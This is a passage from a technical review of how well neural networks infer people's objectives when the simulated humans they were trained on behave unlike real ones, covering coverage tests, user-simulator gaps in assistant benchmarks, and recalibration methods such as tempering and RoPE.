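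Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the worst case less likely. But the flight example and one of their own experiments show that extra options alone can push belief the wrong way. In that experiment, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This extra path led to an underconfident and very inaccurate posterior, with a regret of 0.666.

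### Small errors and shrinking intervals

None of these experiments measured coverage. Hong and colleagues scored the distance between the inferred and true rewards, Chan and colleagues mainly used log loss, and Freedman and colleagues measured regret and the change in the posterior's spread. Measuring coverage can reveal an overconfident posterior even when the inferred reward is close to the true one.

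Suppose the model again assumes that, 90% of the time, travellers pick a flight worth 1 more than the alternative, but the real figure is 88%. With unlimited data, the inferred difference in value is 0.91. The squared error is then less than 0.01, which counts as a success by the standard of Hong and colleagues. But as choices accumulate, the credible interval shrinks around the wrong value. With a broad prior, an 80% interval contains the true difference about 71% of the time after 100 choices and only about 21% of the time after 1,000. This model would work well for an assistant that needs only a rough estimate, but an assistant that asks questions only when its interval is wide would stop asking too soon.

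### Contaminated response times

Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024) report the most detailed tests on amortized networks in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*. They trained a network on the drift-diffusion model, then added responses that the model had not produced, each with a random choice and a response time they set.

A single added response among 200 noticeably changed the estimates. A response faster than one second lowered the estimated non-decision time (the time taken to see the stimulus and press the key) and raised the estimated caution. In the model, non-decision time must be shorter than the fastest response, so when a fast guess lowers it, every other response seems to contain more deliberation. Slow responses mainly distorted other parameters, especially the speed at which evidence builds up.

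Wu and colleagues also measured the breakdown point, the share of contaminated responses at which the estimates become unreasonable. For the standard network, one extreme response in 100 was enough.

These failures include both kinds of error a network can make. In a simpler test, a network estimated the mean of a normal distribution from 20 observations. Adding an outlier of 100 moves the exact posterior mean by 100/22, or about 4.5, and the network's estimate moved by the same amount, so the network had computed the right answer for a false model. In the drift-diffusion model, however, several responses of 0.01 seconds produced a negative average for the non-decision time. The prior rules out negative values, so no exact posterior could have this average, and the network's approximation must have failed as well.

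As a remedy, Wu and colleagues contaminated the training data too. They gave each simulated response a 10% chance of being replaced by a random choice and a response time equal to the absolute value of a draw from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. The breakdown point rose to about 25% for both very fast and very slow responses. When they drew the false response times uniformly from 0 to 20 seconds instead, the network was more robust to slow responses but broke down earlier on fast ones, which that distribution seldom produces.

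This protection makes estimates worse when the data are clean. With 100 responses per person, the Cauchy-trained network was 12–24% less accurate, depending on the parameter, and its posteriors were roughly 17–32% wider. Training with less contamination reduced the widening but also lowered the breakdown point. Wu and colleagues recommend a contamination rate of 5–10%.

They also applied both networks to recordings of three people who judged whether patterns were bright or dark. People usually decide less cautiously when told to hurry. The robust network found this effect in the raw data, but the standard network missed it because of a few very fast responses.

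### Changing the simulated user

Recent experiments apply the same design to language-model assistants, using a second language model as the user. They score the assistant's success, not a posterior over objectives.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and tested each copy with all of them. Some simulators were models with instructions to play a user, and others had learned from real users' messages. Language-model judges scored the conversations from 0 to 100:

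| Trained with | Tested with role-play | Tested with the learned user | Tested with a second learned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Role-play | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-play with personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Learned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The assistants are almost indistinguishable with the role-playing user and differ only with the learned users, including one that was not used to train any of them. In a study of 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the learned user to the untrained one 58% of the time, compared with 51% for the assistant trained with simple role-play. *MIMESIS* (2026) similarly reports that switching from GPT-5.5 to a purpose-built user simulator in training improved the assistant with all nine test users, none of which was used in training.

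However, training on the right kind of error doesn't always help. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, hid each sentence of a simulated customer's replies from the assistant with a probability of up to 40%. On retail tasks, an assistant trained with complete replies succeeded 53.9% of the time when tested with complete replies and 41.2% with 40% of the sentences hidden. One trained with hidden sentences succeeded 47.1% and 39.2% of the time in the same tests. On booking tasks, instructions that made the assistant ask five times as often after a hidden sentence hardly changed its success. A training method that rewards individual turns by comparing them with similar situations in other conversations did help on those tasks. It raised a smaller model's success from 72.0% to 76.8% with 40% of the sentences hidden.

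*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) drops a more basic assumption, that users already know what they want. Its simulated shoppers form some preferences only after seeing examples or hearing an explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found the right product for 57.0% of shoppers who could answer any question, but for only 27.7% of these less expert ones. When 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater, all of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. The coverage table assumes that each simulated person has a fixed true objective, but if a shopper has no view on a feature yet, there is no true weight for the posterior to cover.

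### Errors that nobody put in

A cross-simulator table covers only the errors its designers chose, and success on several simulators doesn't guarantee success on the next. In *The CAMELS project* (2023), a network was trained on maps from IllustrisTNG to infer how clumpy the matter in the universe is. It was also accurate on maps from SIMBA but failed on those from a third simulator, ASTRID. The failure was hard to foresee because the ASTRID maps resembled the training maps more closely than the SIMBA maps did. *Robust Field-level Likelihood-free Inference with Galaxies* (2023) found that training on ASTRID, whose simulated universes vary widely in their number of galaxies, gave more robust results than training on either of the other two. A human simulator that covers a wide range of behaviour may help in the same way, though its designers still have to choose that range.

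The table also doesn't show how common each error is among real people, so its average over all columns doesn't estimate real performance. In the flight example, the table has no column for the earlier travellers who follow an employer's unrelated preference in 70% of choices. For them, the network trained on employers' rules would have an average confidence of 86.4%, as in the 70% column, but a hit rate of only 50%. This network seems the safest choice in the table because its confidence there is never more than three percentage points above its hit rate.

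## Evidence from real people

Coverage is easy to measure for simulated people, whose objectives the researcher chose. Nobody can observe a real person's objective, so researchers use substitutes:

| Substitute | What the researcher knows | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned goals | The goal each participant received | Posterior calibration, for people pursuing an assigned goal |
| Held-out choices | Choices that the network has not seen | Predictive calibration |
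| Simulated and real behaviour in the same task | How both groups behave | Whether the simulator is realistic, and how it errs |

### Goals that the experimenter assigns

Experiments that assign people a goal come closest to a direct test. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps a player build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the player sees a blueprint of the house. The objective θ is the finished house, which has one of ten block types (including air) at each of 1,100 locations. About 10⁴⁰⁰ houses are possible. The player and the assistant both gain a point when an action brings the building one step closer to θ and lose a point when an action moves it one step away.

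The assistant's network takes the history of both players' actions as input. Its reward head, the part that infers the objective, returns a probability for each block type at every location. Laidlaw and colleagues trained this head on simulated players with known goals, using the negative log-probability of the true house as the loss, as in neural posterior estimation. Other heads propose the assistant's actions, estimate future rewards and predict what the player will do next. A search procedure then tries out possible moves and scores them by their expected reward.

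The quality of the assistant's moves therefore depends on the reward head's calibration. Suppose the head gives a 70% probability that a location should be stone and 30% that it should stay empty. Placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If such locations should be stone only 40% of the time, the true expected reward is −0.2, and the assistant creates extra work for the player.

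Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models as training partners. Two only maximise reward. One of these uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a bonus for randomness that makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational. The other uses AlphaZero, an algorithm best known for playing chess and Go. Three more models imitate recordings of five people building houses from blueprints. One was trained on recordings of people building alone, one on recordings of people building with a human helper, and one on both. The last three use piKL, which combines each imitation model with a search for actions that earn more reward.

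The researchers measured each model's cross-entropy on real players' actions, which is the average negative log of the probability it gave to what the person did. Lower is better. They also let each model build houses alone:

| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with helper | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
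| Imitation, alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Imitation, with helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Imitation, combined | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, with helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| piKL, combined | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The PPO model gave people's actual moves a typical probability of about 0.0005%, compared with 14% for the combined piKL model. Even a uniform guess among the game's more than 20,000 actions would do better, at about 0.005%. The combined imitation model predicted single moves best, but its small errors accumulated, and it built only half as much as real people in ten minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combined piKL model because it predicted moves almost as well and worked at a human pace.

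A simulated player's pace affects what an assistant infers. After three minutes, the PPO model had built 79% of its house, while real people had built 25% of theirs. Suppose a location is equally likely to be stone or empty in the blueprint, and players fill locations in random order. If the location is still empty after three minutes, an assistant that uses the PPO model's pace lowers the probability of stone to 0.21 / (0.21 + 1), or 17%. For real people, the correct value is 0.75 / (0.75 + 1), or 43%.

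Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it for 100 games with every other model. This cross-simulator test measured how much of the house the pair completed and how many actions the player needed, but not coverage. Assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. With its own training partner, the chosen assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179.

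Sixteen people took part in the final study. Each received a different house that was not in the training data and built it five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with a human expert, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. Participants were impressed that the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections, such as by breaking several other wrong blocks after a player broke one or two.

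Laidlaw and colleagues knew every participant's goal, so they could have tested posterior calibration directly with a reliability curve comparing the reward head's probabilities with the blueprints, but they do not report one. Fewer actions and higher ratings show that the inferences were useful, but an assistant can be useful even if its 90% predictions are right only 75% of the time.

A reliability curve for these participants would need careful interpretation for three reasons:

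- **Few independent cases.** Sixteen games give 17,600 predictions at any one moment, but they come from only 16 houses. If the head misjudges the height of a wall, it gets a whole row of blocks wrong at once.
- **Easy locations.** No house can be larger than 9 × 8 × 8 blocks, so at least 524 of the 1,100 locations lie outside every possible house. The head can predict these without watching the player, and they would make the average look better.
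- **Separate predictions.** The head gives each location its own distribution. If a top row of ten blocks is either all stone or all empty, with equal probability, the head can correctly give each block a 50% probability of being stone. Multiplying these probabilities gives only a 0.1% probability that the whole row is stone, when the correct value is 50%.

Assigned goals also leave two assumptions untested. The experimenter decides how common each goal is, so the test can't reveal a wrong prior about what people want. And people may pursue an assigned goal differently from one of their own. Paid volunteers told to find cheap flights might choose them 90% of the time, while distracted travellers who want cheap flights choose them 70% of the time. A network trained on a simulator that assumes the 90% rate would then be calibrated for the volunteers but overconfident about the travellers.

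Other studies with human participants are less suited to this test. In the study by Hong and colleagues, the people who played the landing game had a known goal, but the researchers pooled their recordings. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, the volunteers played the assistant.

### Why accurate forecasts are not enough

Held-out choices are easier to obtain than assigned goals. A researcher gives the network some of a person's choices and compares its forecasts with the rest. This tests predictive calibration, which a network can have even if its posterior over the person's objectives is badly wrong.

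Suppose the cheap flight on a booking site always leaves early and the expensive one always leaves late. Half of the travellers want a low price and half want an early departure, and all of them pick the flight that matches their objective 90% of the time. The simulator gets this reliability right, but its prior says that 95% of travellers want a low price. Both objectives make every booking equally likely, so the posterior stays at 95% however many bookings the network sees. The site then starts to offer cheap late flights and expensive early ones:

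| Prediction | Stated probability | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| The next booking from the old menu is the cheap, early flight | 90% | 90% |
| The traveller wants a low price | 95% | 50% |
| The next booking from the new menu is the cheap, late flight | 86% | 50% |

The network's forecasts are perfectly calibrated on the old menu, so more bookings from that menu would never reveal the error, while held-out choices from the new menu would reveal it at once. The best held-out choices therefore require trade-offs that differ from those in the data the network already has. Even such choices do not expose every error, as the earlier example of reversed choices showed.

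Poor forecasts don't always mean the posterior is wrong, either. Suppose travellers choose carefully in the morning and carelessly in the evening. A network that has correctly inferred their objectives from morning bookings will still be overconfident about their evening bookings.

### Undershooting a target

The same ambiguity occurs in experiments on movement. When people throw an object at a target, they may throw short because they believe the target is nearer than it is, or because they prefer undershooting to overshooting. Both explanations can predict the same throws, but only the second concerns what the person wants.

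Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, infer both the belief and the cost of errors from such behaviour. Their network amortizes the person's decision instead of the researcher's inference. Given what the person perceives and their beliefs, costs and noise level, it returns the action with the lowest expected cost. A sampler then uses the network to compute a posterior over each person's beliefs, costs and noise level. Training takes 10 minutes, and 20,000 posterior draws for 60 trials take about 10 seconds.

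For 100 simulated participants with a simple cost function, the estimates were as accurate as those based on the exact optimal action. Straub and colleagues then simulated a person whose cost function penalized overshooting about two and a half times as much as undershooting. The posterior contained the true parameters but showed a strong correlation between the cost and the believed distance. Across 100 such simulations, fixing either parameter at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate.

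The remedy is to change the task, as with the new flight menu. When a target is harder to see, people rely more on their prior belief about its distance, while the cost of overshooting stays the same. In another simulation, with effort as the cost, 45 trials at each of two levels of visibility separated belief from cost better than 90 trials at either level alone.

Straub and colleagues applied the method to data from three experiments with real people, and show one participant from each:

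- **Throwing a bean bag.** The participant threw too far at near targets and not far enough at distant ones. The inferred belief about the typical distance was close to the real average of 2.15 metres, which makes this explanation plausible.
- **Sliding a simulated puck.** The participant tended to fall slightly short. The inferred belief was very uncertain, and the data could not distinguish between the cost functions.
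- **Producing a given force.** The participant was quite accurate, but the inferred belief about the typical force varied greatly with the assumed cost function.

In the force task, a researcher who tried only one cost function could fit the data well and get a narrow posterior for the participant's belief, without noticing that a different cost function would have moved that posterior. Comparing how well the cost functions predict the data helps only when their predictions differ.

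### Survey answers and when to stop asking

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses held-out answers to test a system that infers people's values from surveys. The system applies Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning to these answers, representing each person with a vector z of 32 numbers, and adds Kim and Kim's swap loss to prevent posterior collapse. It then refines the mean of z with 100 optimisation steps on the person's own answers.

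The larger test used the World Values Survey, an international survey on topics such as religion, politics and ethics. Xu and colleagues trained the system on 3,956 people from the US and the UK and tested it on 848 others, with about 130 answers per person as input. They also used PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans. This test is more demanding because the held-out questions differ in kind from the input questions. The system received only 18 answers about general beliefs, such as whether the world is safe, and had to predict opinions on medicine, science and risk.

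As controls, the researchers replaced each person's z with a population average or with another person's z:

| Held-out answers | Own z | Population average | Another person's z |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, all questions | 78.9% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| World Values Survey, questions that divide people | 71.1% | 58.7% | 55.1% |
| PrimeX, all questions | 63.2% | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| PrimeX, questions that divide people | 60.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% |

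The differences between the columns rule out posterior collapse, but we can learn little from them about the system's confidence, because accuracy counts a correct answer the same whether the system gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. A competing method that represents each person by a single point, with no uncertainty, reached 78.0% accuracy on the World Values Survey.

Xu and colleagues also used z to steer the answers of a language model, Llama-3-8B. The steered model predicted 64.9% of the World Values Survey answers correctly, 14 percentage points less than the value model that supplied z. The two models did equally well on PrimeX. An assistant may therefore act incorrectly on a posterior even when the posterior is correct.

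The results were worst for people with unusual views. In PrimeX, 38% of answers differed from the most common one. Steering raised accuracy on these answers by 11.2 percentage points, but only to 24.4%, and lowered it by 3.7 points on the rest. This resembles the earlier example, where an exact posterior was overconfident about people far from the population average, although here the researchers measured accuracy rather than confidence.

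VISTA also uses its posterior to choose the next question and decide when to stop. After each answer, it takes 64 draws of z and estimates how each draw would answer the remaining questions. If all draws agree on a question, its answer would reveal nothing about z. VISTA asks the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the target answers. It stops when the best remaining question would provide less than a set fraction ε of the information the first one provided.

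On the World Values Survey, this rule stopped after an average of 8.1 of 131 questions and achieved about 94% of the improvement that a person's full record would bring. Always asking ten questions gave no significant further gain. On PrimeX, the rule stopped after about a quarter of the available questions and achieved 62.5% of the improvement.

This kind of stopping rule depends on how quickly the posterior narrows. If a network counted every answer twice, its posterior would be as narrow after four answers as a correct one after eight, so it would stop after about half as many questions. Xu and colleagues chose ε using a set-aside group of people. That can compensate for a posterior that is too narrow for everyone, but not for one that is too narrow only for some people. The good average stopping point therefore doesn't show that the posterior is calibrated, and Xu and colleagues don't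 report its coverage or calibration error.

Xu and colleagues also compared z with a separate questionnaire on moral values, which the UK participants had completed but the system had not been given. The main direction in which z steered the language model correlated at 0.49 with how much people valued loyalty, authority and purity. Because the system was not predicting these answers, this is further evidence that z captures something about people's values. But a correlation does not depend on scale, so it can't show whether the posterior has the right width. They also caution that survey answers are only modestly related to behaviour.

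### Calibrated forecasts from reward models

Researchers have measured predictive calibration most directly for reward models, which score a language model's responses according to human preferences. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods that give each response a reward r and an uncertainty u. Three take the average and spread of several predictions, and the fourth computes an approximate posterior for the network's last layer. Each method gives an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a constant the researchers set.

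The Bradley–Terry model converts these reward intervals into bounds on the predicted probability that people prefer one response to another. Suppose response A has a reward of 1 ± 0.5 and response B has a reward of 0 ± 0.5. The predicted probability that people prefer A is 73%. The smallest plausible difference in reward is 0 and the largest is 2, so the bounds are 50% and 88%.

The researchers checked the forecasts with reliability curves. For two representative models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was below 0.1 with all four methods. The smaller model's most certain forecasts tended to be slightly overconfident. The researchers had chosen each method's settings partly for good calibration on other data, so calibration might be worse with untuned settings.

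The check on the bounds is weaker. It records an error only when the actual frequency lies outside the bounds, and this error was below 0.01. But bounds of 0% and 100% for every comparison would have zero error, so a low error does not show that the intervals have the right width.

Reward models can also make correct forecasts while the uncertainty about their rewards is meaningless. Suppose one model gives two responses rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 101 and 100. Both predict a 73% preference for the first response, because only the difference matters. But the standard deviation between the two models' rewards for the same response is about 71. *RewardUQ* prevents this in two of its methods with a training term that keeps rewards centred near zero.

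These results are limited evidence about people. The main training data come from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored the responses. The models also predict one set of preferences for everybody, so even perfect calibration would not show that they accurately predict what any one person wants.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Two studies from 2026 compare simulated and real users on τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. A user writes to the agent with a request, such as returning an order, and the agent has to carry it out under the company's rules. A program then checks whether the company's database is in the right state. Normally a language model plays the user, but both studies also gave the model's instructions to people.

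*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 language-model simulators on 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people completed every task, so the researchers could also measure how much real users differ from one another. They combined similarity in behaviour, in the agent's success and in users' ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

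The simulators were generally too polite and too cooperative, and they gave too much information at the start. GPT-4o is a typical example:

| Share of the user's messages | Real people | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. It succeeded with 63.6% of real users and with up to 77.8% of simulated ones. The four models trained to imitate users made it look worse, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complex instructions. On 50 tasks, adding a description of the observed differences to a simulator's prompt made some features more realistic but lowered the overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

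Zhou and colleagues also report a calibration error, the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users on tasks of similar difficulty. GPT-4o had the lowest error of the main simulators, at 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of real people. Chance explains much of an error this small, because even two identical populations could differ by about 0.09 if each task had one conversation and the tasks fell evenly into five difficulty groups. GPT-4o therefore produced nearly realistic success rates even though it behaved unrealistically, so a match in outcomes does not validate a human simulator.

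In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied fewer tasks but more varied users. Participants from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by running each one five times with a simulated user, also played by GPT-4o.

For US participants, the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent's overall success rates were much closer, at 45.2% with real users and 50% with simulated ones, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of real ones. On tasks where it succeeded with 60% of simulated users, it succeeded with only 39.0% of real ones.

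Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers selected them. The same five simulated runs determined both a task's difficulty level and its simulated success rate. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, so some tasks at the 0% level were probably easier than they appeared. Each level also contains only three tasks.

Comparisons between groups don't have this problem, because all groups faced the same tasks. The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rates with these groups were 50.6% and 39.4%. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for Indian participants. A simulator can therefore substitute reasonably well for one group and poorly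 for another, which an average over all users would hide.

Both studies have limits as evidence about real customers. Participants played a role and had no money or order of their own at stake. The automatic check of success is also imperfect. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, users thought 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded. Zhou and colleagues used word lists and text patterns, which are approximate, to identify behaviour such as politeness.

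Both calibration errors compare an agent's success rates, so neither concerns inferred objectives. But the differences in behavior would matter for a network trained on simulated customers. If simulated customers who care about price nearly always say so in their first message, the network will treat silence about price as strong evidence that a customer doesn't care about it. Real customers are often brief, so their silence is much weaker evidence.

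The same design could test posterior calibration, since every participant's written instructions stated the customer's goal. After each message, a network would assign probabilities to the possible goals, and researchers would compare those probabilities with the goal in the instructions. They could also use some of these labelled conversations to correct the network and keep the rest for testing.

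## Correcting the posterior after a failed check

The right correction depends on which check failed. If a network fails simulation-based calibration, researchers can repair it using only data from simulated people. If it passes but real people behave unlike the simulated ones, the repair needs data from real people, and usually an assumption about how the two groups differ.

### Widening intervals with simulated people

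For a network that computes the wrong posterior, the obvious repairs are more simulations and a larger network. When retraining costs too much, researchers can adjust the network's output instead. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, turn simulation-based calibration into such an adjustment, applied to one weight at a time:

1. Draw many objectives from the prior and simulate behaviour from each.
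2. Run the network on each simulated person and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its posterior for the weight.
3. Compute the z-score (θ* − μ)/σ, where θ* is the person's true weight.
4. Find the standard deviation s of all the z-scores. For an exact posterior, s is 1.
5. For a real person, stretch the posterior draws around their mean by the factor s.

In one test, Cai and colleagues made an exact posterior three times too narrow. The method estimated a factor of 3.08, and the stretched 95% intervals contained the true value 95.1% of the time. In another, they used a variational method to fit a textbook model of an effect measured in eight schools. A sampler's posterior was about twice as wide as the variational one, but the recalibration factor was about 2.5 because the extra width also compensated for the variational posterior being off-centre by an amount that varied between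 data sets.

The adjustment does not correct the dependence between weights. In the earlier example of two rewards with a correlation of 0.9, the variational intervals were 0.44 times the correct width. Widening them by a factor of 2.3 restores the coverage of each reward, but the two are still independent in the posterior. The factor s is also an average over all simulated people. If the network is overconfident about business travellers and underconfident about holidaymakers, s can be close to 1 and leave both errors in place.

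Cai and colleagues show that tailoring the adjustment to one person, by drawing the objectives in the first step from that person's posterior, damages even an exact posterior. For example, if a weight has a standard normal prior and is measured once, as y, with equally large noise, the exact posterior is centred at y/2 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The adjustment moves the centre to 3y/4 and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.61. Posterior SBC avoids this problem because it gives the network the person's original behaviour along with the new simulation.

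Recalibration assumes that the simulator is right. A network that gives the exact posterior under a wrong simulator already has s = 1, so recalibration leaves the network's overconfidence about real people unchanged.

### Training on behaviour with added errors

A network becomes more cautious if its training data include people who behave less regularly than the original simulator assumes. Suppose half of the simulated travellers follow their objective in 90% of choices and the other half in 70%. After a four-to-one split, the exact posterior for this mixture is 96.0%, compared with 99.9% for the first group alone and 92.7% for the second. Wu and colleagues applied the same idea by contaminating simulated response times.

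Robust neural posterior estimation, the method of Ward and colleagues, corrects for errors at inference time. Its sampler, described earlier as a way to find misspecified summaries, proposes records that the simulator could have produced before errors were added. The network computes a posterior for each proposed record, and these are averaged to give the corrected posterior. A summary far outside the simulated range then has little influence. The method assumes that most summaries fit the simulator, and the sampler has to run again for every person. A faster variant, noisy neural posterior estimation, adds errors of the same form to the simulated summaries during training.

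Both versions specify the form of the errors in advance. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* estimates their size from unlabelled records of real behaviour. The method first trains a network to learn the simulator's likelihood. It then treats each real record as a simulated one plus normally distributed noise, and fits the noise and the posterior network together to maximize the probability of the real records. Finally, it trains the posterior network on simulated records with the fitted noise added.

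The same work compares several methods on four scientific tasks, with 100,000 simulations and, for the methods that use them, 10,000 unlabelled observations. The tumour data lack cells that have died, the epidemic data have weekend reporting delays, the pendulum recordings are four times as noisy as the simulator assumes, and the stars come from a group that is unusual under the prior. The table gives a coverage score, which is 0 for a calibrated posterior, negative for an overconfident one and −0.5 at worst:

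| Method | Tumour | Epidemic | Pendulum | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −0.44 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.29 |
| Noisy training | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| Learned error model | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Domain adaptation | −0.44 | −0.48 | −0.39 | −0.24 |
| Self-consistency loss | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.41 | −0.49 |

Noisy training worked well on the first two tasks but made the network worse on the star task, where the real error was in the prior and did not resemble the added noise. The learned error model did best overall, although it was underconfident on the pendulum task and gave poor coverage when it had very few real records. All of these comparisons come from the paper that introduced the learned error model, so the other methods may not have been tuned as well.

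The learned error model also assumes that real behaviour is a corrupted version of simulated behaviour and that θ keeps its meaning. In the flight example, a similar method could estimate from the travellers' splits that they follow their objective in only 70% of choices. It would then correctly lower its confidence to 92.7% after a four-to-one split. But travellers who follow an employer's unrelated preference in 70% of choices produce the same splits, so the method would return 92.7% for them too, although its answer would be right only half the time.

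### Domain adaptation and self-consistency losses

Domain adaptation trains the summary network to give real and simulated people the same distribution of summaries by adding the maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups' summaries to the training loss. This assumes that the two groups have the same mix of objectives and that matching their summaries preserves the information about θ. Suppose 80% of real travellers want cheap flights and 20% want comfort, but the prior assigns 50% to each. If the summaries match perfectly, the network's average probability of "comfort" for real travellers is 50% instead of 20%. A detection test on the same summaries also no longer finds a gap between the two groups.

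Domain adaptation hardly changed the scores in the comparison above. Senouf, Wehenkel and colleagues likewise found that a version of it failed completely when the simulator was badly wrong (*Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, 2025).

In *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, Mishra and colleagues use real records to correct the network's computation. Their loss needs no labels. It penalises variation in the self-consistency ratio, which is constant for an exact posterior. For a traveller with 25 cheap and 25 comfortable bookings, a record almost absent from the training data, the loss pushes the network towards the correct 50%.

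The target is still the posterior of the assumed human model, so any error in that model remains. The poor scores on the first three tasks are therefore unsurprising. The result for the stars is more troubling, because the error in the estimated parameters rose from 1.58 to 5.84 even though the simulator was correct and only the prior was wrong. This may be because the likelihood came from a network trained on simulations that contained few such stars. The Boltzmann-rational model has a formula for the likelihood, which would avoid this problem.

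### Tempered posteriors

A tempered posterior gives behaviour less weight than Bayes' rule does:

p_η(θ | x) ∝ p(θ) · p(x | θ)^η

This is the ordinary posterior when η = 1 and the prior when η = 0. It is the simplest generalized Bayesian posterior, a family that also includes methods that replace the likelihood with another measure of fit. Many of these methods still need a sampler for each person.

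Tempering can correct the flight example exactly. If the simulator assumes 90% reliability but the true reliability is 70%, setting η = 0.39 lowers the posterior from 99.9% to 92.7% after a four-to-one split and from 90% to 70% after a three-to-two split. Tsvilodub and colleagues similarly rescaled a language model's overconfident decoded beliefs.

Tempering assumes that the evidence favours the right objective, but less strongly than the model implies. When travellers follow an employer's unrelated preference, only η = 0 gives the right answer. When they choose the opposite of what they want, the right value is −1, which no one would try without evidence that choices are reversed.

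### What a few labelled people reveal

That evidence can come from labelled people, whose objectives the researcher knows. Reversed choices cannot be detected from unlabelled bookings, but they make the network confidently wrong about nearly every traveller. Comparing its inference with the known objective of just one labelled traveller will therefore almost certainly reveal the error.

An error that affects only a minority of travellers takes more labels to detect. If employers' rules reverse the choices of one traveller in ten, the network is wrong about 10.7% of travellers instead of the expected 0.9%. With 20 labelled travellers, an alarm at two or more mistakes detects this 65% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. With 50 labelled travellers, an alarm at three or more mistakes detects it 91% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%.

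### Correcting a network with labelled data

*Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (Wehenkel, Gamella et al., 2024) also uses labelled data to correct the posterior. Its method, robust posterior estimation (RoPE), copies the summary network from a network trained on simulations. For each labelled record, it simulates new records with the same θ and trains the copy so that its summary of the real record matches the average summary of the simulated ones. A real traveller who wants comfort but books cheap flights therefore gets a summary close to those of simulated travellers who book comfortable flights.

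A few labels cannot cover every kind of behaviour, so RoPE then matches the unlabelled real records with simulated ones by optimal transport, a technique for pairing two groups at the lowest total cost. If Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the summaries of real record i and simulated record j, the method chooses non-negative weights Pᵢⱼ to minimise

Σ Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + γ Σ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

In the basic version, every real record receives the same total weight, and so does every simulated record. The corrected posterior for person i is the average of the network's posteriors for the simulated records, weighted by Pᵢⱼ. The constant γ sets how widely each person's weight is spread over the simulated records. A small γ concentrates the weight on a few records and can make the posterior overconfident, while a very large γ spreads it evenly and returns the prior.

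Wehenkel and colleagues tested RoPE on four synthetic tasks and two physical devices, a tunnel with a controllable light source and another with fans. They kept γ at 0.5 and scored each method on 2,000 labelled cases. Even with very few training labels, RoPE was the only method that stayed calibrated or slightly underconfident on every task while narrowing the prior considerably. Networks trained directly on the labels caught up in accuracy as the labelled set grew, but tended to remain overconfident. In the light tunnel, RoPE was still the best method with more than 1,000 labels.

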